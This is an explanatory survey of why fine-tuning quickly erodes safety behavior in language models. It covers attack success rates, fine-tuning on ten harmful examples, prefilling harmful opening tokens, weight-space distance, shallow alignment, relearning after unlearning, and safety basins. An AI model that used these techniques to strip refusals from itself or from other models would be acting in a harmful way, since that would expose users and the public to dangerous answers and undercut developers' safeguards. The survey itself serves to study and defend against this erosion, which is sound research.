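# Loss-landscape explanations for how quickly fine-tuning removes safety behavior

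## How quickly fine-tuning removes safety behavior

A large language model goes through at least two stages of training before release. In pretraining, a developer produces a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of text. The base model can continue almost any document, including one that explains how to do harm, and pretraining does not penalize this. In alignment training, the developer turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, by training it on instructions paired with good answers and usually on preferences between answers.

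Many users then train the aligned model further on their own data, such as a company's code or a school's lessons. This third stage, fine-tuning, takes far less data than the first two, but it often unintentionally makes the model start answering harmful requests it used to refuse. This loss of safety behavior under further training is called safety erosion, and a handful of examples can cause it. Several explanations draw on the geometry and dynamics of training, meaning where the aligned model lies among all possible parameter settings and how later training moves it. A rival explanation is based on what the model retains from pretraining.

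### Scoring refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For N test requests,

ASR = (number of answers scored as unsafe) / N.

The difficulty is in how answers are scored. The quick method is keyword matching. A program searches each answer for stock phrases like "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This works only because refusals are so formulaic. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information".

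Keyword matching can count a harmless answer as harmful, or a harmful one as a refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both errors. Asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article that found no such link, but the answer counted as harmful because it contained no stock refusal phrase. Another model gave instructions for attacking a website and ended by noting that such attacks are illegal, and the word "illegal" made the answer count as a refusal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that keyword matching counted a base model as refusing, though it had never learned to refuse. When they tested it in the aligned model's chat format, it had repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions) included in that format.

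The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that applies a rubric to the request and answer together. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. The choice of method changes the ASR. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching gave 44.6% and the judge 31.8% after benign fine-tuning, but keyword matching gave 77.0% and the judge 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. ASRs from different studies are therefore only loosely comparable, and comparisons within one study are more reliable.

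### The founding result

In a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on explicitly harmful examples (a harmful instruction with a compliant answer) and, separately, on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses.

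| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ASR before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

None of the ten harmful training examples appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just to repeat memorized answers. The whole procedure cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

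The benign rows differ from the harmful ones in at least two respects. The effect is much smaller, and it took a full pass through a dataset of thousands of instructions, whereas ten examples were enough in the harmful case. More training also didn't always erode safety further. On Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five, probably because overfitting had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested that benign fine-tuning might erode safety because the model forgets its earlier alignment or because being helpful is in tension with being harmless, but they tested neither explanation.

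### Newer and larger models

Both of those models are long out of date, but there is little sign that better alignment training or larger size has since fixed the problem for explicitly harmful data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples left Google's Gemma-2-2B with an ASR above 70% on each of three test sets, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba lost its safety behavior in the same way.

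*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. It scored answers with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that also credits an answer for being specific and convincing. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. In the main experiment, all 21 open models, some with purpose-built defenses, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of their general ability. But *TamperBench* searched over many training configurations for each model and reported the worst result, so its scores measure how far safety behavior can erode more than how quickly it does.

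Fine-tuning on benign data has more mixed effects. In the largest comparison, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight aligned models on each of five datasets, with three runs per dataset. They used the same procedure throughout, with 1,600 benign examples and 200 training steps.

They mostly used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. For a d × k weight matrix W, LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose product it adds to W. With r = 16 and a 4,096 × 4,096 W, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change to W can have rank at most r, but LoRA doesn't limit its size.

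| Model | ASR of aligned model | ASR where refusal weakened | Runs where refusal weakened, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 9 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 9 |

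"Weakened" here means a rise of at least ten percentage points. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost less of its safety behavior than the 8-billion one, which is weak evidence that size helps. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 points, and the procedure was not quite equal across sizes because rank 16 restricts a large model more tightly than a small one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores after fine-tuning on Dolly, where Qwen2.5 did no better at 32 billion parameters (0.224) than at 14 billion (0.204).

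The kind of data mattered more than the size of the model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven dense models (the eighth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, activates only part of its network for each token). Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly preserved refusal, although the mathematics problems weakened it in OLMo-2-13B. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction-style datasets, its attack success rate (ASR) rose to between 53.5% and 84.4%, compared with 34.0% to 59.0% in the LoRA runs that weakened its refusals.

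Evidence about the leading closed models is thin, because outsiders can seldom fine-tune them. In early 2025, *Illusory Safety* found that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still vulnerable, but these companies had stronger models that were not open to fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for the old and small Claude 3 Haiku when its flagship was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini but not for GPT-5. Removing safeguards is clearly more dangerous in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability widened with size.

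### Weight space, slope and curvature

The geometric explanations need a few tools, and a model with only two parameters is enough to introduce them.

If a model had only two parameters, or weights, θ₁ and θ₂, each setting of the model would be a point on a plane with one axis per weight. This plane is called weight space, and for a real model it has billions of axes. A loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, gives the height above each point, and the resulting surface is a loss landscape. For safety, the relevant loss is low when the model gives refusals a high probability in response to harmful requests.

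Suppose the aligned model sits at (0, 0) and the refusal loss near it, measured from its lowest value, is

L(θ₁, θ₂) = 50θ₁² + ½θ₂².

This is a long trough with steep walls. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 along θ₂ but by 0.5 along θ₁, a hundred times as much. This is because the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, is 100 along θ₁ and 1 along θ₂.

The gradient g lists the slopes of the loss along every axis and points in the direction of steepest ascent. In the simplest training method, each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. Fine-tuning descends the loss on the user's data, which is a second surface over the same weight space, and its downhill direction has no fixed relation to the trough. The model can keep refusing after a long move along θ₂, but a short move along θ₁ is enough to end the refusals.

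The standard way to write this down is the second-order expansion of the refusal loss around the aligned weights θ, for a weight change Δ:

L(θ+Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The first term is the refusal loss before the move. The second, gᵀΔ, is the slope times the step, which is how much the loss would change if the slope were constant. Here g is the gradient of the refusal loss, although fine-tuning produced Δ by following a different gradient. The third term adds the effect of curvature. H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives, and in the two-parameter picture it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If alignment training ended near the bottom of the trough, g is close to zero and the third term accounts for nearly all of the change in loss, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the increase. The expansion is reliable only for small Δ, and a model can move beyond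 that range.

For a model with 8 billion weights, H has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to write down. Researchers therefore work with a stand-in, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the model's output probabilities. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, estimate it block by block from N examples:

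F = (1/N) Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ, where sᵢ = ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the desired answer (for safety, a refusal), and sᵢ is the gradient of that answer's log-probability. For a direction v of length one, vᵀFv is the average squared slope of the log-probability along v. Its maximum over v is the largest eigenvalue of F, which Guo and colleagues use as the curvature in the worst direction. F can approximate H when the model's probabilities match the data well, because the two matrices then agree on average. Otherwise they can differ, and F cannot capture the negative curvature that H sometimes has.

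The two-parameter picture is misleading about random directions. With two parameters, a random direction usually has a fair-sized component along θ₁, but with billions, it has almost no component along any given few directions. An explanation based on a few steep directions therefore also needs a reason why ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights along them.

Nobody can draw such a space whole, so Peng and colleagues plot slices of it. They pick two directions d₁ and d₂, set the weights to θ + αd₁ + βd₂ for a grid of values α and β, and measure a safety score S at each point:

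f(α, β) = S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂).

S here is the attack success rate (ASR), a behavioral score rather than a loss. A refusal can become steadily less probable while the model still produces it, so the ASR can stay flat where the refusal loss is already rising, and then jump. Slices that plot this kind of score are the source of the "safety basin", a region around aligned weights where safety scores stay nearly constant.

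### Three meanings of "quickly"

Claims that fine-tuning removes safety "quickly" conflate three quantities: the number of examples needed, the number of gradient steps, and the size of the change in the weights.

The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes through them, divided by the batch size (the number of examples used in each step). In the ten-example experiment on Llama-2, Qi and colleagues made five passes with all ten examples in each batch, so the model took five gradient steps. More passes through the same ten examples mean more steps. In another of their experiments, ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR to 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The claim that "ten examples suffice" is therefore incomplete without the number of passes, which accounted for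 the increase in this experiment.

Fine-tuning on benign data erodes safety behavior more slowly by both measures, although much of the erosion still comes early. In one set of runs that ended with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps and 22 points by the end.

The size of the weight change, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps). With the common optimizer AdamW, one step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At the rate Qi and colleagues used, five steps could shift any single weight of Llama-2 by about 0.00025. Across some 7 billion weights, such shifts can add up to a distance of around 20, so whether the change is small depends on what it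 is compared with. The number of examples doesn't determine the distance either. For example, Guo and colleagues got very different ASRs from the same 100 benign examples, depending on whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA.

### Four explanations

The proximity account is that aligned weights lie so close to base weights that a short move undoes alignment. The fragility account is that safety holds only in a small region around the aligned weights or depends on a few sensitive directions, along which a small move changes safety behavior most. The forgetting account is that safety erodes through ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an earlier task when it trains on a later one without the earlier data. The reactivation account is that pretraining left the model with a way of responding that complies with harmful requests, alignment made it unlikely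 but left it intact, and fine-tuning makes it likely again.

These accounts do not all explain the same sense of "quickly". Proximity and fragility concern how far the weights must move, so they bear on the number of examples only through how far each example moves the weights. Forgetting concerns what the later data leave out and how long training on them lasts. Reactivation bears most directly on the number of examples. Ten examples cannot teach a model the content of harmful answers across eleven categories, but they might change which of its existing ways of answering it uses. The other three accounts are also compatible with that content coming from pretraining, so this point alone does not settle which account is right.

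The accounts can also be true at the same time. For example, a model might forget its alignment by moving a short distance along a steep direction. Proximity is the easiest of the four to test, because anyone with both the base and the aligned weights can subtract one from the other.

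## How far an aligned model is from its base model

The proximity account rests on three premises:

1. Aligned weights lie close to base weights.
2. A model with the base weights answers harmful requests.
3. Brief fine-tuning moves the weights about as far as alignment training did.

The conclusion is that brief fine-tuning removes safety behavior. All three premises are roughly true of at least some models, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Fine-tuning can move the weights the right distance in any direction, and very few directions lead back to the base model. The argument also needs a reason to think that fine-tuning moves the weights in one of those directions, or that moving them in most other directions removes safety behavior too.

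### How far alignment moves the weights

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the base and aligned versions of eight open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each weight matrix W, Wang computed the relative distance

‖W_aligned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

and averaged the results over the model. The averages ran from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B, and six of the eight were below 5%.

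In other measurements too, fine-tuned weights stay close to the base weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a cosine of at least 0.99 between base and aligned weights in seven released pairs. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 means the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.99) times that length, or about 14% of it. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) reports that fine-tuning changed most individual weights by less than 0.002 in 13-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2.

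Further pretraining on specialized text moves a model much farther from its base than alignment does. Alibaba made the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5 by training the base models on large collections of code and mathematics. Wang found cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 between these versions and their base models, with relative distances of 30% or more.

These distances reflect all the training between the base model and the released aligned model, including training in conversation, coding and mathematics. The share due to refusal training is unknown.

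There are several reasons why alignment moves the weights so little. The learning rates are small. For example, the developers of *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for Tajik, used rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for instruction tuning. Alignment also takes far fewer steps than pretraining. In addition, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains the model to produce answers that score well on a learned measure of human preference, usually includes a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, the training maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for deviating from a fixed reference model, typically the pretrained model or one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. With r for the reward, π for the model in training and β for the strength of the penalty, this is

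E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p favors outputs that q makes unlikely.

The penalty applies to outputs, so any effect on the weights is indirect. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) hypothesizes that the penalty is why preference training against toxic text changed a model only minimally, with the changes spread over all its layers.

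Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's outputs close to the original ones, even without a penalty for moving away from them. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the acceptable ones more likely, so its ideal endpoint is the original distribution with the unacceptable answers removed and the rest scaled up. The KL divergence of that endpoint from the original is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that no other distribution made up only of acceptable answers is closer. Supervised fine-tuning toward one fixed answer that originally had a probability of 1% would end at a divergence of log(100), or about 4.6.

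It is unclear whether reinforcement learning also changes the *weights* less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the relative gap between original and tuned weights was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning for both models tested, and 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of Qwen3-14B's parameters changed under either method, and that the total change was similar. The models in both papers were trained for reasoning, not safety.

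### How far a few steps can go

Take a model with 7 billion weights of typical size 0.02. The length of its weight vector is

√(7 × 10⁹) × 0.02 ≈ 83,700 × 0.02 ≈ 1,670.

Now fine-tune it for five steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, as in the ten-example experiment on Llama-2. With AdamW, each weight then moves by at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the whole vector by at most

83,700 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 21,

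which is 1.25% of its length. The number of weights cancels out of this percentage. It is just the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by the typical weight size, so the same estimate serves for models of any size with similar weights.

| Model | Distance from base to aligned weights | Five steps, as a share of that distance (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | 208% |
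| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | 114% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 8% |

The distances come from Wang, and the last column assumes a typical weight size of 0.02 throughout. Five steps could cover most or all of the distance between the base and aligned versions of Mistral-7B and the two larger Qwen models, but far less than the full distance for the Llama-3.2 models. If only distance mattered, Llama-3.2-1B would need about 26 times as many steps as Mistral-7B to lose its safety behavior.

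The real distance is usually shorter than this upper bound, which assumes that each weight moves in the same direction at every step. If the steps had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the total would be about 9 instead of 21. Rounding can shorten it further. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.00005 is less than half the gap and leaves the weight unchanged. In an early round of runs with weights stored this way, Altaf found that 77–98% of the weights never changed. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to the same rounding. When they trained in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same.

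*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) studies a model that makes decisions in a single pass. The model's released weights have a length of 1,427.2, and fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, or 0.44%. The model isn't a safety-trained chatbot, but this measured change is the same order of magnitude as the estimate.

### Direction and rescaling

These percentages measure distance but not direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, a distance of 1.5% would be about 25 units on the scale of the worked example. If fine-tuning moved the weights 21 units straight toward the base model, they would end up only 4 units from it. If it moved them the same distance at right angles to that line, they would end up √(25² + 21²) ≈ 33 units away, farther than when they started. A random move would be almost exactly at right angles to the line, so it would not bring the weights closer to the base model. Determining whether real fine-tuning brings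 them closer requires examining the weights of models whose safety behavior has eroded.

Two weight changes of the same size can also have very different effects. Altaf replaced the real difference between a base model and its post-trained version with random noise of the same size. The real update produces a working instruct model, but the random one cut accuracy on school math problems from 60% to 5%. Separate fine-tuning runs also diverge. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, nine other checkpoints were farther from the first fine-tuned model (6.5 to 7.5) than that model was from the released weights (6.34).

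Distance in weight space also ignores the fact that very different weights can compute the same function. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, b = 1 both multiply the input by 6, but they are about 4.5 apart in weight space. Language models have many such symmetries. For example, their layers contain scaling factors, and multiplying one of these by a constant while dividing the weights that follow by the same constant doesn't change any output. Wang did this with random constants between 0.5 and 2 in one block of each of three models, and the distance between the base and aligned attention weights rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

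Reordering neurons changes the distance even more. The neurons inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping them along with their connections doesn't change what the layer computes. When Wang shuffled the neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, the cosine similarity between its base and aligned weights fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. At that similarity, the distance between two vectors of equal length is about 141% of their length.

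Distance still gives some indication of how much a model has changed within one training run, because ordinary fine-tuning starts from the aligned weights and is unlikely to shuffle neurons. Comparisons between model families are less reliable, because differences in weight scale can make a family appear closer to its base or farther from it even when behavior is no different.

### Distance in outputs

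These problems make it worth comparing the models' outputs as well as their weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using the 330 harmful instructions from the earlier work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2.

Base models are unsafe by default. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, compared with 0% for the aligned version. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. But when each base model had to continue an answer that began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, but they lacked a tendency to begin one.

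Alignment training seems to change mostly how a response begins. The researchers computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers to the same instructions. It was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model continues it much as its base model would. They call this shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also reports minimal changes from the base model at later positions.

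Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that ordinary alignment training doesn't reward models for refusing partway through an answer. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings that could be penalized. As a result, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50%.

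Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning works so fast. The aligned Llama-2 model gives the openings of harmful answers a very low probability, so when Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the outputs also changed most. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By the estimate above, six steps move the weights by at most 0.6% of their length.

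This supports proximity better than the weight measurements do. The aligned model differs from the base model mainly in how it starts an answer, and fine-tuning on harmful examples acts most strongly on that part. Qi, Panda and colleagues also designed a training objective that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens. Safety behavior survived fine-tuning better with this objective, which suggests that those tokens are part of the cause. However, the same findings fit the reactivation account equally well, since they imply that the aligned model retains the base model's way of continuing a harmful answer.

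Distance in outputs also predicts forgetting better than distance in weights does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on two image tasks, classifying digits as odd or even and classifying clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. They repeated this with different training methods and settings, and compared how well different quantities predicted this loss using R², the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for.

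| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to fine-tuned model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, L2 weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest stretch in any direction) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot. As a further test, the researchers worked out which correct labeling of the digits would keep the network's outputs closest to its original ones. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, as the KL explanation predicts.

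The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71 when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They measured forgetting with general benchmarks rather than harmful requests, so the result applies to refusals only if models forget them in the same way as other abilities. They also say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage performance on old ones.

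### Does distance protect against relearning?

If a change to a model is easy to reverse because the model stays close to where it started, then changes that move the model farther should be harder to reverse. The most direct tests of this prediction come from machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model.

In one experiment in *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on 50,000 labeled pictures, then used various unlearning methods to make it forget a set of unusual airplane pictures. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifier on only the remaining pictures. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%.

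A control makes this convincing. The researchers also trained a network from scratch without the airplane pictures, which would take far too much compute for a large language model. That network scored about 50% on those pictures both before and after the same further training. The retained pictures therefore did not contain enough information to classify the forgotten ones. The unlearned networks must still have held that information in their weights, even though their outputs no longer showed it.

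Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for properties that distinguished the methods that resisted relearning from the rest. One was the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights. The easily reversed methods had moved the weights only a little, and methods that moved them farther generally resisted relearning better.

The other was linear mode connectivity, which describes what lies on the straight line between two models. For models with weights θ_A and θ_B, take the mixtures

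θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

for values of t from 0 to 1 and test each one. If performance stays good all the way along, the two models are linearly connected. If it drops in the middle, there is a barrier between them. The network trained from scratch had a barrier between it and the original, but several easily reversed networks had none.

Distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier did. Networks trained specifically to create a barrier stayed relatively close to the original weights and resisted relearning less well than networks trained directly to move away from them. Even adding random noise to all the weights and then retraining on the retained pictures gave strong resistance. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The effect also appeared only for unusual examples, because a network can classify typical ones correctly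 without having seen them.

By both of these measures, alignment looks easy to reverse in most language models. Wang found no barrier between base and aligned weights in four models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), but found a large rise in loss along the path for Llama-3.2-1B. Wang measured loss on predicting Wikipedia text, so the results show that a model can move from aligned to base weights without losing its ability to model language, but they don't show where along the path it stops refusing.

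Distance is a much worse predictor in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used five unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set to remove facts about fictitious authors from two Llama-3.2 models, producing 30 checkpoints. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on a mix of forgotten and retained data and measured how much of the forgotten material it relearned. The rank correlation between L2 distance and relearning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. A measure of *which* weights had moved had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning.

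That measure treats a large weight as important for whichever material, forgotten or retained, activates its input more. The score is high when the unlearning update mostly changes weights important for the forgotten material and avoids those important for the retained material. The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so training on retained data will barely change weights whose inputs that data barely activates. This reasoning holds less well when the attacker also has some of the forgotten data, so Chen and colleagues tested the measure under that condition.

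This result could be partly circular, because one of the five methods was Chen and colleagues' own and used the same principle as their measure. Without that method's checkpoints, the correlation was −0.74 for their measure and only −0.10 for distance. Distance can be badly misleading in particular cases. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a pruning method that set weights to zero moved the model 192 units and a training method moved it only 1.5, but the pruned model regained about twice as much of the forgotten text on average. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving it about as far as their own method did. The noise removed almost none of the model's hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, as its accuracy on questions about the subject fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

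Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the methods they compared, since pruning moves weights a hundred times farther than the usual training methods for unlearning in language models. Distance is a weak predictor at best in the language-model study, which is the more relevant one here. Both studies concern unlearned knowledge rather than refusals, though. An aligned model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge to do so, which no one has tried to remove. Neither study includes the equivalent of the trained-from-scratch control for refusals, which would be a language model that never learned in pretraining to comply with harmful requests.

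### Pushing the aligned weights farther out

The most direct test for refusals is to increase the distance and see whether safety lasts longer. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, did this without any extra training. They took the change that alignment had made to each weight matrix, ΔW = W_aligned − W_base, and added more of it:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW).

Proj_k keeps only the part of ΔW that lies along its k strongest directions, and α sets how much of that part to add. In the main experiment, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B themselves on 65,600 preference examples. They then used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which made the change along those six directions 2.25 times its original size.

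| Fine-tuning data | ASR afterwards, ordinary alignment | ASR afterwards, extended alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples that put obedience first | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Dolly (benign) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 32% | 9% |
| School mathematics (benign) | 11% | 0% |

The extended model learned the new tasks about as well as the ordinary one. On mathematics, for example, it scored 36.5% instead of 37.1%.

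This result seems to support the proximity account, but the added distance helped only along certain directions. If distance alone mattered, extending all of ΔW would protect safety behavior better than extending six of its directions, because it moves the weights farther for the same α. Perin and colleagues instead got their best results by extending only the strongest directions, and extending all of ΔW made the model produce meaningless text sooner.

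The benefit was also uneven. In a Llama-2 model aligned on only 22,500 examples, the extension raised the ASR after obedience training from 69.3% to 81.3%. In Mistral-7B it barely helped against Alpaca, lowering the ASR from 80% to 77% in one version and from 69% to 66% in another. It gave no advantage on mathematics at the higher learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

Perin and colleagues do not attribute the successes to distance from the base model as such. When they mapped the attack success rate (ASR) around the Llama-2 model, the ordinary aligned weights sat in a narrow valley close to the boundary with unsafe behavior. The extension had moved the weights into a wider, flatter area, where the same fine-tuning pushed them in the same direction without reaching the boundary.

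## Safety basins around aligned weights

The idea that an aligned model sits in a valley comes from Peng and colleagues, who measured how far the weights of four open chat models could move before the models stopped refusing. The safety basin they found is flat, with a sharp edge. In one version of the fragility account, fine-tuning removes safety behavior by moving the weights past that edge. Whether this explains how quickly safety erodes depends on the distance to the edge, which varies greatly with direction.

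### Mapping the basin

To draw a one-dimensional map, Peng and colleagues:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction d.
2. Rescale d in each layer i to the length of that layer's own weights: d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.
3. Set the weights to θ + αd̂ for a series of values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by 10% of its own length.
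4. Give each resulting model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and compute the ASR by keyword matching.

Without the rescaling, the same step could be huge for one layer and trivial for another.

The four models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2's base weights. In each, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near its starting level for small α and then rose almost vertically. Two-dimensional maps had the same shape. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

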